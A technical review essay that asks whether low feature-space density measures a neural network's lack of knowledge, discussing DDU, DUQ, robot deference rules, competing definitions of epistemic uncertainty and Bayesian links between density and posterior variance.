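# Whether low feature-space density measures an agent's lack of knowledge

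## Feature density and the rule of asking for help when it is low

Feature density measures how close a new input lies to a neural network's training data in the network's internal representation. Researchers calculate it by fitting a probability density to the representations of the training examples and evaluating that density at the representation of the new input. Many of them read a low value as a sign that the model lacks knowledge about the input, and some robot builders use feature density, or a similar measure, to decide when a machine should ask a person for help. The measure is appealing because it takes little compute and because models tend to know least about inputs unlike their training data. But it doesn't measure whether the model learned the right answer, so a model can be right where density is low or wrong where it is high.

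### From inputs to features

An image classifier passes its input through a stack of layers. The first layer takes in the raw pixel values, each later layer transforms the previous layer's output, and the last one produces a probability for every class. Shortly before the last layer, the image is represented by a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. This list is the feature vector, z, and the function that computes it from the input x is the feature map, f, so z = f(x).

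Training adjusts the feature map so that the last layer can separate the classes, so distances between feature vectors come to reflect the differences that help with that task. Two photographs that differ in nearly every pixel can have almost the same vector if both show a spaniel. A detail that never helped to tell the classes apart may not affect z at all.

Fitting a density to the raw inputs instead has a poor record. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which an image's likelihood under such a model failed to identify images from outside the training distribution.

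### Fitting a density to the features

A simple and much-cited way to estimate feature density is Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), which Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues proposed in a 2021 paper of the same name.

1. Train a classifier on labelled data. DDU constrains the training slightly, so that inputs which differ stay apart in feature space, but otherwise this step is ordinary.
2. Run every training example through the finished network once and keep its feature vector, which DDU takes from the last convolutional layer.
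3. For each class c, compute the mean μ_c of its feature vectors and their covariance S_c, a matrix that records how much each feature varies within the class and which features vary together.
4. Give each class a weight π_c equal to its share of the training examples.
5. For a new input x, compute z = f(x) and evaluate

q(z) = π_1 N(z; μ_1, S_1) + … + π_C N(z; μ_C, S_C),

where C is the number of classes and N is the Gaussian density, the bell curve in as many dimensions as z has entries. Each class contributes one bell, and q(z) is the height of their weighted sum at z.

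In practice people work with the logarithm, which also shows what drives the score. For one class in d dimensions,

log N(z; μ_c, S_c) = −½ D_c² − ½ log det S_c − (d/2) log 2π, with D_c² = (z − μ_c)ᵀ S_c⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

Only D_c, the Mahalanobis distance, depends on the new input. It measures the distance from the class mean in units of the class's own spread, so a step counts for more in a direction where the class hardly varies. Some systems use this distance instead of the density. For a single Gaussian, the distance and the density rank all inputs identically.

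Suppose there is one feature and two equally common classes, each normally distributed with variance 1, with means 0 and 6. The density q(z) is about 0.2 at z = 0, the centre of the first class, about 0.004 at z = 3, halfway between the classes, and about 3 × 10⁻⁹ at z = 12, well beyond the second class. A classifier that computes class probabilities from the same two distributions is undecided at z = 3 but all but certain at z = 12, because 12 is far on the second class's side of the boundary. The low density at z = 12 shows that there were no data there, which the class probabilities do not show.

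DDU therefore uses both the density q(z) and the entropy of the class probabilities (their spread over the classes). A low q(z) marks the input as foreign. Where q(z) is high, the entropy separates clear cases from ambiguous ones. The cut-off for "low" comes from the densities of the training examples, so setting it requires no examples of foreign inputs. The fit uses labels only to sort the feature vectors into classes, and the procedure never compares the classifier's predictions with the correct answers.

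The 2020 paper by van Amersfoort and colleagues had already introduced a similar method, Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification, or DUQ. It gives every class a centre in feature space, the centroid e_c, which it updates during training as a running average of the class's feature vectors. For a new input it computes K_c = exp(−‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / 2nσ²) for each class, where W_c is a learned matrix, n the length of the centroid and σ a fixed scale. The prediction is the class with the largest K_c, and the uncertainty is the distance to that nearest centroid. Each K_c has the shape of a Gaussian, so an input far from every centroid in DUQ corresponds to an input of low density in DDU, although DUQ ignores how common the classes are. Mukhoti and colleagues object that DUQ's single number conflates ambiguous images with unfamiliar ones, because an image that falls between two centroids is far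 from both, much as an unfamiliar image is.

Both methods need only one run of one network. The common alternative is an ensemble, which measures uncertainty by the disagreement among several separately trained networks and needs more compute with each network added. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) places DDU and DUQ among the methods that need little compute but still reach the top tier at detecting foreign inputs.

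### How researchers grade the score

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. Researchers usually evaluate a score meant to distinguish the two by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This equals the probability that the score ranks a random out-of-distribution input above a random in-distribution one. A random score gets 50% and a perfect one gets 100%, as Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) explain in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. DDU reaches about 98% when the training data are small photographs of animals and vehicles and the out-of-distribution inputs are pictures of house numbers.

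Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, so more data could reduce it, whereas aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, which more data of the same kind would not reduce. Mukhoti and colleagues use low feature density as a stand-in for high epistemic uncertainty and, as is common, test it by out-of-distribution detection. In *probly*, a paper on a software library for uncertainty methods, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) write that out-of-distribution detection serves mostly as a proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty estimates, since an input from a distribution the model was not trained on looks like a clear case of missing knowledge.

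Low feature-space density may measure an agent's lack of knowledge, but the AUROC doesn't take into account whether the classifier's answers are correct. A detector could score 100% on a set of foreign inputs that the classifier labels perfectly.

### Asking when the density is low

For a classifier on a benchmark, a misread score costs little. It costs more once an agent acts on it. Suppose the agent can turn to a mentor, a human or another system that can choose the action in its place. The plain deference rule is then:

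ask the mentor if q(f(x)) < τ; otherwise act.

The threshold τ is the only free choice. If an engineer sets it at the density below which 1% of familiar inputs fall, the agent will ask for help on about 1% of familiar inputs. This determines how often the agent interrupts the mentor in ordinary conditions, but it does not limit the mistakes the agent makes when it does not ask.

*Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes Sirius-Fleet, a system that uses a rule of this kind. Robot arms carry out household tasks while people stand by. A network that has learned to predict upcoming camera images turns each view into a feature vector. For every task, the system stores a set of cluster centres computed from earlier runs and measures the distance from the current vector to the nearest centre. When the distance exceeds the task's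 threshold, which is set from the distances in held-out recordings, the system alerts a human, who watches and can take over the arm. It applies the test to several predicted futures as well as to the present, so it can alert the human before anything has gone wrong. Distance to the nearest centre gives nearly the same ranking as a density built by placing a round bell curve of equal width and weight on each centre, though the distance is not literally a density.

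The features come from the image-predicting network and not from the policy, the separate network that chooses the robot's movements, so the distance cannot directly measure how well the policy has learned to handle a scene. The system also has a second alarm, a classifier trained on past human interventions to recognise when a failure is approaching. Liu and colleagues report success rates above 95% for robots and humans together, but with two alarms and a human correcting errors, that figure is weak evidence of how well the distance rule works on its own.

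Such monitors are still used on newer robots. *SentryVLA* (2026) applies a Mahalanobis distance to the hidden state of π0, a model that turns camera images and a language instruction into arm movements.

### Novelty and ignorance

The deference rule uses a novelty score, which is high when an input is unlike the training data, as a proxy for ignorance. An answer counts as "known" here if the model's own output is about as good as the best one available. Comparing whether the answer is known with whether the input is familiar shows when the proxy works.

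| | Answer known | Answer unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input (high density)** | The agent acts, correctly. *A routine scoop of rice.* | The agent acts and should have asked. *Plenty of data, but a pattern the model failed to learn.* |
| **Novel input (low density)** | The agent asks for nothing. *A fly lands on the table.* | The agent asks, correctly. *The spoon has left the bowl and the robot is stuck.* |

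In *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (2025), Moletta, Welle and colleagues fitted a mean and covariance to the feature vectors of a robot's training demonstrations, then tracked the Mahalanobis distance while the robot moved rice between two bowls. In the trial they examine closely, the weakest policy, trained on only 20 demonstrations, reached a distance of about 160 when the spoon moved outside the target bowl, and the robot never recovered. For two stronger policies, the distance started near 40 and stayed much lower throughout. An alarm based on this distance would have gone off at the right time, although in the experiment the operator decided when to step in.

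In the same recordings, the distance for both strong policies peaks near the end of the trial, which the researchers attribute to the robot stopping abruptly and shaking its camera. This peak could trigger a false alarm, because the shaking image is novel but an operator would have had nothing to correct. The distance also did not track skill among the better policies. One moved 49 grams of rice on average and the other 41, but their distance profiles were similar.

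Harmless novelty is common enough in robotics that Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) built a filter for it in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*. Their monitor compares camera features with Gaussian statistics from demonstrations, and they note that it will react to a fly on the table or an object shifting in the background. A second model, which takes images and text as input, therefore assesses whether each flagged scene endangers the task. This filter removes false alarms but also causes the system to miss a few failures. It uses information about the task that the feature statistics alone do not contain.

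Sometimes the data are not enough to determine which cell of the bottom row an input belongs to. In an example from van Amersfoort and colleagues, the label depends only on the sign of a variable x₁, apart from a little noise, while a second variable x₂ varies around zero and has no effect. The input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1000 is then far out of distribution. With the same training set, the right response depends on what x₂ represents. If x₂ is the temperature on a distant planet, the model is right to ignore it and the answer is known. If x₂ is a medical measurement, a value of 1000 is alarming and a doctor would want to hear about it.

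The top right cell is the more dangerous one for a deferring agent, because the rule doesn't prompt it to ask for help. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) constructs a one-dimensional example where the truth is known exactly. In one region the true curve oscillates too fast for the fitted model to follow, and in another the training data were thinned out. The paper measures ignorance by regret, the model's expected loss minus the loss of the best possible predictor. Reducing regret requires rejecting inputs where the model is wrong, such as those in the oscillating region, while detecting foreign inputs requires rejecting those in the thinned-out region. The two selections differ widely, even with every quantity known. The oscillating region may not show missing knowledge in the strict sense, since regret also counts errors that come from the model's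 limits and that more data might never fix. But the error still matters when the agent decides whether to ask a mentor.

A better detector would not remove the mismatch between novelty and ignorance. Paplhám and colleagues point out that the best possible score for out-of-distribution detection is p_out(x)/p_in(x), the density of foreign inputs divided by the density of in-distribution inputs. If foreign inputs are equally likely to turn up anywhere, p_out(x) is constant and the score simply ranks inputs from lowest in-distribution density to highest. The score uses neither the correct answers nor the model's predictions. In their tests of fourteen methods, including DDU, ranking the methods by out-of-distribution detection gave almost unrelated results to ranking them by regret on one image dataset (correlations of 0.18 for similar foreign inputs and 0.04 for very different ones). On a dataset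 of faces and ages the two rankings agreed moderately (0.64 and 0.47), so how far novelty and ignorance differ depends on the data.

The table also rests on the assumption that a novel input gets a low density. That holds only if the feature map preserves whatever makes the input novel, and it may not. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the features of their game-playing agent, whose goal was to reach a coin, did not encode the coin at all.

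## What lack of knowledge means, and whether uncertainty divides in two

Whether low density measures a lack of knowledge depends on what "lack of knowledge" means, which researchers disagree about. So far, this report has counted an answer as known if the model's output is about as good as the best one available, which compares the model with the truth. Other definitions depend only on the model's own beliefs, or on how much further data would help, so the same input can count as known under one definition and unknown under another.

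### Five definitions

Suppose three learners have to predict the toss of an unfamiliar coin that lands heads with probability θ. Anna is sure the coin is fair, so θ = ½. Ben thinks every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Carla is sure it is a trick coin, with either two heads or two tails, and thinks the two equally likely. All three put the chance of heads at ½. They differ in their second-order distribution, which is a distribution over the possible values of θ. Each value of θ in turn determines a distribution over heads and tails.

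The most widely used definition of epistemic uncertainty is the mutual information between the prediction and the parameters. In a neural network, θ stands for all the weights, and Bayesian updating on the training data D produces a distribution over them. With H for entropy,

I(y; θ | x, D) = H[p(y | x, D)] − E_θ H[p(y | x, θ)].

This is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the entropy that would remain, on average, if someone revealed θ. Researchers usually call the remaining entropy aleatoric and the difference epistemic. Each learner starts with one bit of total entropy. Revealing θ would leave Anna's entropy at one bit but reduce Carla's to zero, because it would tell her how the coin will land.

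Posterior variance measures how much the prediction varies across the hypotheses that are still plausible. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) uses the variance over θ of the probability of a given class.

Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, start from a decision instead. Let ℓ(a, z) be the loss from taking action a when the truth is z. A learner's uncertainty after n observations, h[p_n], is the loss it expects from the action it considers best. If the action is a single guess and the loss is the squared error, h is the variance. If the action is a full probabilistic forecast and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth, h is the entropy. The value of m further observations is then the expected reduction

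h[p_n] − E(h[p_{n+m}]),

where the average runs over the data that a particular way of collecting them would really produce. As m grows without limit, this becomes the reducible part of the uncertainty, and the rest is irreducible.

Excess risk, the regret that Paplhám and colleagues measured, is the model's expected loss minus that of the best possible predictor. *JUCAL* (2026) describes a similar idea, that anyone who knew p(y | x) exactly would have no epistemic uncertainty at x, even if several classes remained possible. Nobody can compute excess risk from the learner's beliefs alone, because it depends on the true p(y | x).

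| | Anna: surely fair | Ben: any bias | Carla: trick coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, in bits | 0 | 0.28 | 1 |
| Posterior variance | 0 | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| Excess log loss if the coin is fair, in bits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Excess log loss if it lands heads 90% of the time, in bits | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

If the coin is biased, Anna predicts as badly as the others, even though her mutual information is zero. If it is fair, Carla predicts as well as anyone could, even though her mutual information is the highest possible.

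In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), John Maynard Keynes distinguished the balance of the evidence, which is how strongly it favours a conclusion, from its weight, which is how much relevant evidence there is. New evidence can raise or lower a probability, but it adds weight either way. James Joyce, in *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence* (2005), connects weight with stability, since a probability based on more evidence tends to move less when new data arrive. If Ben watches 1,000 tosses and counts 500 heads, he still gives heads a probability of ½. One more head would then move him only to about 0.5005, whereas a single head before those tosses would have moved him to 2/3.

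Of the five, weight is the closest to feature density. Both grow with the amount of data, regardless of which conclusion the data support. The pseudo-count, which multiplies density by data size, treats the result as an amount of evidence. But Keynes meant relevant evidence, and density counts all data nearby in feature space, so it measures weight only to the extent that nearby data are relevant.

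### The argument for density as a proxy

Mukhoti and colleagues take their definition from a 2017 paper by Kendall and Gal, and it describes how epistemic uncertainty behaves. Their case for density has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Epistemic uncertainty at x is a quantity that is high when the model has not seen x, and that falls once x joins the training set and the model updates.
2. Low feature density behaves in this way. An unseen point far from the training data has a low density, and adding the point to the data raises the density there.
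3. So low feature density can serve as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, under certain assumptions about the features.

They also tested this behaviour by training networks on larger and larger portions of a set of handwritten digits, some deliberately ambiguous. Feature density rose as the data grew, while the entropy of the class probabilities stayed roughly the same.

The argument's weak point is that many quantities behave as the first premise requires. One example is a memory that only stores the training inputs. Its score is 0 if x is stored and 1 if it isn't. The score drops from 1 to 0 when x joins the training set, so it meets the definition. Yet it has no connection with what the model can predict. If we shuffle the training labels and retrain, the classifier becomes worthless, but the memory's score stays the same at every input.

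The memory does no better alongside a good classifier. DDU's network correctly labels about 96% of the test images in the benchmark of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The memory gives all of these images the maximum score, except any exact duplicates of training images. It gives a training image a score of 0 even if the network still gets it wrong.

So the behaviour in the first premise isn't enough to make a score epistemic, and on the excess-risk definition it isn't necessary either. Models are trained to do well on inputs outside the training set, so a good model has little left to learn at most of them. The earlier example of the temperature on a distant planet is an extreme case, where the input is far from all the data and the model still has the answer. Bickford Smith and colleagues say that Kendall and Gal's account misleadingly implies that epistemic uncertainty grows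 with distance from the training data.

Mukhoti and colleagues can reply that they offered density as a proxy only when the feature map is sensitive and smooth. This means that distances between feature vectors must stay within fixed multiples of the distances between inputs, which is the bi-Lipschitz constraint. The memory's score isn't smooth, since changing one pixel of a training image takes it from 0 to 1. A density over smooth features falls off gradually, so a training image also counts as evidence about images that resemble it. The constraint matters in practice, too. The densities of familiar digits overlapped with those of unfamiliar pictures of clothing in two networks without the constraint, but not in a residual network with it.

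This answers the memory example, but it leaves a gap between density and knowledge because the constraint concerns only inputs and features. If DDU's trained last layer were replaced with random weights, the classifier could only guess, yet every density would stay the same. In practice, the last layer learns from the same data as the features. Inferring knowledge from density therefore also requires assuming that the right answer changes slowly across feature space compared with the spacing of the training examples, and that the network has learned those examples. If both assumptions hold, high density indicates a known answer, but low density still doesn't indicate an unknown one, since a simple pattern can continue well past the data.

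### Many quantities under two names

The argument also assumes that epistemic uncertainty is a single quantity that density can stand in for. In the standard introduction, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) note that researchers long treated uncertainty as almost synonymous with ordinary probability. A single probability can't distinguish Anna from Carla, and safety requirements gave researchers a reason to separate such cases. But the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" now cover far more than two quantities.

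Bickford Smith and colleagues find that the word "epistemic" is used for three different quantities: the entropy of the parameters, the mutual information, and the drop in predictive entropy that unlimited new data would bring. Many settings of a network's weights can produce the same predictions, so uncertainty about the weights need not affect any prediction. Mutual information is at best an estimate of the long-run drop in predictive entropy, and it can be a poor one. They tested it on models that were simple enough for exact Bayesian updating and certain to find the truth eventually. Even then, the estimate could be far off after only a few observations, because the model has to simulate its future data from beliefs that are still poor.

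Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that two common definitions of epistemic uncertainty contradict each other. One equates it with mutual information, and the other with whatever uncertainty vanishes as training data accumulate. Suppose that inputs can only be 0 or 1, and that J is the result of a hidden coin flip. At input 0 the labels are random and independent of J, while at input 1 the label is J. All the training data come from input 0, and the model has to predict the label at 1. Its uncertainty is one bit, all of it mutual information, because revealing J would settle the label. More examples at 0, however many, would not reduce this uncertainty, although a single example at 1 would remove it.

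Young concludes that whether uncertainty can be reduced depends on how the data are collected, and divides uncertainty into three parts: aleatoric uncertainty, uncertainty that more of the same data would remove, and uncertainty that only data from elsewhere would remove. A density score would correctly flag input 1. It would still flag it after the data included the single example that settles the question, because input 1 would then make up one part in a billion of the data.

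Data can even create mutual information. In another of Young's examples, J and the target Y are independent coin flips, so learning J reveals nothing about Y. Once a sensor reports whether the two match, learning J would reveal Y. The mutual information has therefore risen from zero to one bit, although Y is still as hard to predict without J as it was before.

Researchers also disagree about Carla's epistemic uncertainty. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-Language Model Agents*, use a learner in her position to show how far the schools diverge. Those who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between hypotheses consider hers maximal. Those who count the remaining hypotheses consider it close to zero, since only two are left. Those who use density think it depends on how much training data lay near the input.

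Wimmer and colleagues proposed the axioms behind the counting view in 2023, along with three objections to the entropy-based measures. Complete ignorance, which they identify with Ben's uniform distribution, should have the highest epistemic uncertainty, but Carla's mutual information is higher. Spreading beliefs more widely around the same average should increase uncertainty, but Ben and Carla have the same total entropy. Shifting a distribution without changing its width should leave uncertainty unchanged, but moving θ from uniform between 0.3 and 0.7 to uniform between 0.45 and 0.85 raises the mutual information from about 0.039 bits to about 0.043, although the variance stays the same.

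The objection about spreading applies to the total. Grünefeld and colleagues are wrong to present it as a failure of mutual information itself, which rises from Ben to Carla and never falls when beliefs spread out around a fixed average. In judging who is more ignorant, an agent that has to act should care more about whether the hypotheses disagree than about how many there are. It has good reason to ask someone if two hypotheses recommend opposite actions, but not if a thousand all recommend the same one.

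### What the estimates mix up and leave out

Even with an agreed definition, researchers would have to estimate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately. Kirchhof and colleagues cite tests by Mucsányi and colleagues (2024) in which the two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. The aleatoric estimates were also about as good as the epistemic ones at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. This weakens the usual evidence for density, since a score meant to capture noise can pass the same test, and so passing it doesn't show that a score measures lack of knowledge.

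Ensembles are the usual standard of comparison, but Young's results also count against them. Where training determines the prediction, separately trained networks converge on the same output, so their disagreement shrinks to zero even if the mutual information stays positive. In one experiment, the disagreement fell by three orders of magnitude while the true mutual information stayed flat. Where training leaves the prediction open, the disagreement reflects the networks' random starting weights, on a scale the engineer chose.

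Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026), in *Position: Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete*, list five ways in which a model can end up away from the truth:

- No model in the chosen family matches the truth.
- Training systematically misses the best model in the family, for example because of regularisation, which favours simple functions.
- A different sample of training data would have given a different model.
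- Different starting weights or a different order of examples would have done so too.
- The new inputs come from a different distribution than the training data.

Existing estimators capture some of the variation between models but none of the systematic error, because measuring that requires knowing the truth. On artificial data, Jiménez and colleagues fitted an ensemble to a curve that oscillates quickly on the left, with almost no noise, and is simple but noisy on the right. The networks all missed the oscillations on the left in the same way. The ensemble therefore gave low epistemic uncertainty there and modelled the error as noise that didn't exist. A density score might have done better by accident, since the training inputs were also sparser on the left.

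Density is most closely related to the last item on the list, a change in the inputs. In *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, Aldoma, Gurbindo and Brando propose treating uncertainty about the domain as a third source, alongside epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Low feature density arguably fits this third category better than either of the other two.

### The same distance under the opposite name

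Kumar, Poggi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features*, measure aleatoric uncertainty by Mahalanobis distance in feature space, reasoning that blur, occlusion and poor light push an image's features away from the overall average. For their system, which detects objects in video, they fit a single Gaussian to the feature vectors of a calibration set and measure how far each new detection lies from its centre. DDU's distance has the same form, but with one Gaussian per class. For epistemic uncertainty, Kumar and colleagues use other signs, including how few close neighbours a feature vector has.

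The name given to the uncertainty matters because the system's next step depends on it. Mukhoti and colleagues take a large distance to mean that more knowledge would help, while Kumar and colleagues take it to mean that the image itself is poor, so their system does not switch to a larger model.

They report a correlation of 0.48 between the distance and the detection error in one video. But missing knowledge also causes errors, so the correlation can't show which name is right. They also report almost no correlation (0.048) between their two scores, but they chose the weights in the epistemic score partly to keep that correlation low. Their claim that the distance doesn't react to gaps in the training data is hard to reconcile with DDU's results, where density picked out clear pictures of an unfamiliar subject, house numbers. Mukhoti and colleagues also used density to detect degraded versions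 of familiar photographs. A score that reacts to both unfamiliar subjects and degraded images is a novelty score, and neither name describes it.

### The case for keeping the distinction

A defender of the split can accept most of this and blame the mathematics. Sale, Kotelevskii, Panov and Hüllermeier defend the split in a 2026 paper whose title calls the dichotomy "meaningful and indispensable for machine learning". According to *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026), they attribute its problems to the limits of current mathematical frameworks.

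The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on how a researcher sets up the problem, but it can still be sharp once the setup is fixed, so the common complaint that it moves looks weaker than it sounds. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which is random until someone measures the coin's physical state and can predict how it will land. Gruber and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, observe that reducibility depends on what one counts as knowledge, and Gillis and Trappenberg call the entropy split a modelling convention. Even Bickford Smith and colleagues, who would like to drop the old vocabulary, keep a division into reducible and irreducible uncertainty, but they require the researcher to state the loss, the learning method and the source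 of new data first.

Alamri and colleagues go further and derive the competing measures from a single formula. Let p be the true distribution, q_θ the prediction of a model with parameters θ, and q̄ the average prediction. Draw outcomes from the model's own prediction and score the truth on them with the log loss. The expected loss then splits exactly:

expected loss = KL(q̄ ‖ p) + I(y; θ) + E_θ H[q_θ],

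where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The last two terms are the familiar epistemic and aleatoric ones. With squared error in place of log loss, the epistemic term becomes a variance. On this view the measures don't compete, because each belongs to a different loss. It also explains why shifting a distribution changes its mutual information: the log loss is more sensitive near 0 and 1 than in the middle.

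The first term is systematic error, the gap between the average prediction and the truth. Jiménez and colleagues count it as epistemic uncertainty that the estimators miss, while Alamri and colleagues treat it as a separate check against reality. An agent deciding whether to ask for help gains little from settling this, because the error does the same harm whatever it is called and the agent can't calculate it from its own beliefs.

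The high correlations between estimates are harder to dismiss. Better methods might remove them if they come from bad approximations, but Kirchhof and colleagues cite a result from Gruber's group that, even for a plain linear model, prediction intervals combine noise and estimation error in a way that doesn't split into a sum.

The practical case for the distinction is better, since there is evidence for using two signals even if "epistemic" and "aleatoric" are the wrong labels for them. Bickford Smith and colleagues found that choosing training examples by mutual information yields more useful ones than choosing by total entropy, even where total entropy is the better estimate of what the model could eventually learn. Kumar and colleagues' system switches to a larger model only when its epistemic score is high and its aleatoric score is low, which saves about 60% of the computation with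 little loss of accuracy.

An agent deciding when to defer needs the distinction for a similar reason. If it asks whenever its total uncertainty is high, it will consult its mentor about coin tosses, which the mentor can't predict either. It needs to estimate how much better the mentor would do. This is excess risk measured against the mentor instead of the best possible predictor, so it depends on what the mentor knows, and the density of the agent's training data provides no information about that.

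## When density tracks Bayesian posterior variance

The case for density is strongest when lack of knowledge means posterior variance and the feature map is fixed, so that the only unknown is how the answer depends on the feature vector z. In the simplest Bayesian model of that dependence, a density score ranks inputs exactly as the posterior variance does. In more flexible models, the variance depends roughly on the density multiplied by the number of training examples.

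### Linear regression on features

Suppose the answer is a number y that depends linearly on the d features:

y = a + wᵀ(z − μ) + ε,

where μ is the mean feature vector of the n training examples and ε is Gaussian noise with variance σ². The intercept a is the answer at the mean, and w holds one slope per feature. The variance of the prediction follows in four steps.

1. Start from a prior so weak that the data overwhelm it. The posterior covariance of the parameters is then σ²(AᵀA)⁻¹, where A has a row (1, (z_i − μ)ᵀ) for each training example.
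2. The centred features sum to zero, so AᵀA splits into two blocks: n for the intercept and nS for the slopes, where S is the covariance matrix of the training features.
3. The intercept therefore has variance σ²/n, the slopes have covariance σ²S⁻¹/n, and the two errors are independent.
4. The prediction at a new z is a + wᵀ(z − μ), so its variance is the sum of the two contributions:

v(z) = (σ²/n)(1 + M²), with M² = (z − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(z − μ).

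M is again the Mahalanobis distance, here measured from the mean of all the training data instead of a class mean. At the mean, only the overall level of the prediction is uncertain. Farther out, the effect of an error in the slopes grows in proportion to the distance. With 1,000 examples and σ² = 1, the posterior variance is 0.001 at the mean, 0.01 at M = 3 and about 0.1 at M = 10.

Now fit a single Gaussian density q to the same feature vectors. Its logarithm is a constant minus M²/2, so

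v(z) = (σ²/n)(c − 2 log q(z)),

where c is the same for every input. A lower density always means a higher variance, and the two scores put any set of inputs in the same order. An agent that asks its mentor when q(z) falls below a threshold would ask on exactly the same inputs if it used the matching threshold on v(z).

Park and Blei (2023), in *Density Uncertainty Layers for Reliable Uncertainty Estimation*, derive the same link for a model without an intercept and with a prior of any strength. Their Gaussian is centred at zero, and the prior slightly widens it in every direction. Because the model has no intercept, it always predicts 0 at z = 0, so its variance there is zero even if all the training data lie far away. Park and Blei then propose the link as a design rule, under which the variance of a model's output should be proportional to the negative log density of its input, up to a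 constant. They build this rule into each layer of a deep network. Since they impose the relation there rather than derive it, their networks' good benchmark results show that density is useful, but not that an exact posterior over a deep network would follow the rule.

The linear formula is used in practice. A common shortcut leaves the network as it is and applies Bayesian methods only to the weights of its last layer, which makes the model a Bayesian linear regression on features. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) computes the variance this way from 64 features in a single run of the network. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) uses the same kind of regression for linear probes, which are simple models fitted to the internal features of a language model.

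The labels appear nowhere in v(z), and this weakens the earlier objection that density ignores them. Shuffling the training labels leaves the exact posterior variance unchanged too, as long as σ² is known. If the model has to estimate σ² from the data, shuffling raises the estimate and multiplies the variance by the same factor everywhere, so the ranking of inputs still doesn't change. Anyone who accepts posterior variance as the measure of ignorance in this model can't reject density for ignoring the labels. (In classification the labels do affect the posterior variance, and no such simple formula exists.)

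Even here, the match between q and v has two limits. First, doubling the data halves v everywhere but leaves q about the same. Second, the match holds for one Gaussian fitted to all the data, while DDU fits one per class. In the earlier example with two classes centred at 0 and 6, the pooled data have mean 3 and variance 10. Linear regression has its lowest posterior variance at z = 3, between the classes, where DDU's density is about 45 times lower than at either class centre. The low variance there is reasonable, because data on both sides leave a straight line little room to move in the middle. A model's variance could agree with DDU's density only if the model allowed the fitted function to bend between the clusters.

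### Gaussian processes and kernel density

A Gaussian process is the standard Bayesian model of this more flexible kind; *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) calls it canonical. It is a probability distribution over functions, under which the function's values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The kernel k(z, z′) gives the covariance between the values at z and z′ before any data arrive. After n noisy observations, the posterior variance is

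v(z) = k(z, z) − k_zᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k_z,

where the matrix K contains the kernel for every pair of training inputs and the vector k_z contains the kernel between z and each of them. The first term is the prior variance and the second is the part that the data have removed. Again, no labels appear.

With the squared-exponential kernel, k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖²/2l²), two function values are strongly correlated if their inputs lie well within the length scale l of each other. The prior variance is 1 everywhere. After training on a single example with a noise variance of 0.1, the posterior variance is 0.09 at the example, 0.67 one length scale away and 0.9999 three length scales away, where the example has reduced the uncertainty by almost nothing.

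D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, use this kernel to connect variance with density. They rewrite the formula as

v(z) = k(z, z) − Σ β_i(z) k(z, z_i),

with one weight β_i for each training input z_i. A kernel density estimate places a small bump on every training point and adds the bumps up, and the sum above looks much like one. Since k(z, z) is the same everywhere, they describe the variance as roughly a constant minus the density.

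They present this as a loose analogy, but it is looser than their account suggests. They say the weights β_i are never negative, but they can be. If there is no noise and two training points lie in the same direction from z, one and two length scales away, the points' weights are 0.83 and −0.37. The second weight is negative because the model corrects for what the nearer point has already contributed, which a density estimate does not do.

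There is a case, however, where the analogy becomes an accurate approximation. If the training points lie many length scales apart, K is close to the identity matrix and

v(z) ≈ 1 − Σ k(z, z_i)² / (1 + σ²).

The square of a squared-exponential kernel is another squared-exponential kernel, narrower by a factor of √2. The sum of squared kernels is therefore a kernel density estimate multiplied by n and a constant. The same holds for closely spaced data if the noise is large enough that K is negligible compared with σ²I, with σ² in place of 1 + σ².

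"A constant minus the density" can't be right once the data are both plentiful and informative, because the sum keeps growing while the variance can't fall below zero. With m examples at a single point, the variance there is σ²/(m + σ²). For σ² = 0.1, this is 0.09 after one example and 0.001 after a hundred. Each further example reduces the variance by less, so in dense regions the variance is closer to the inverse of the number of examples than to a linear function of it.

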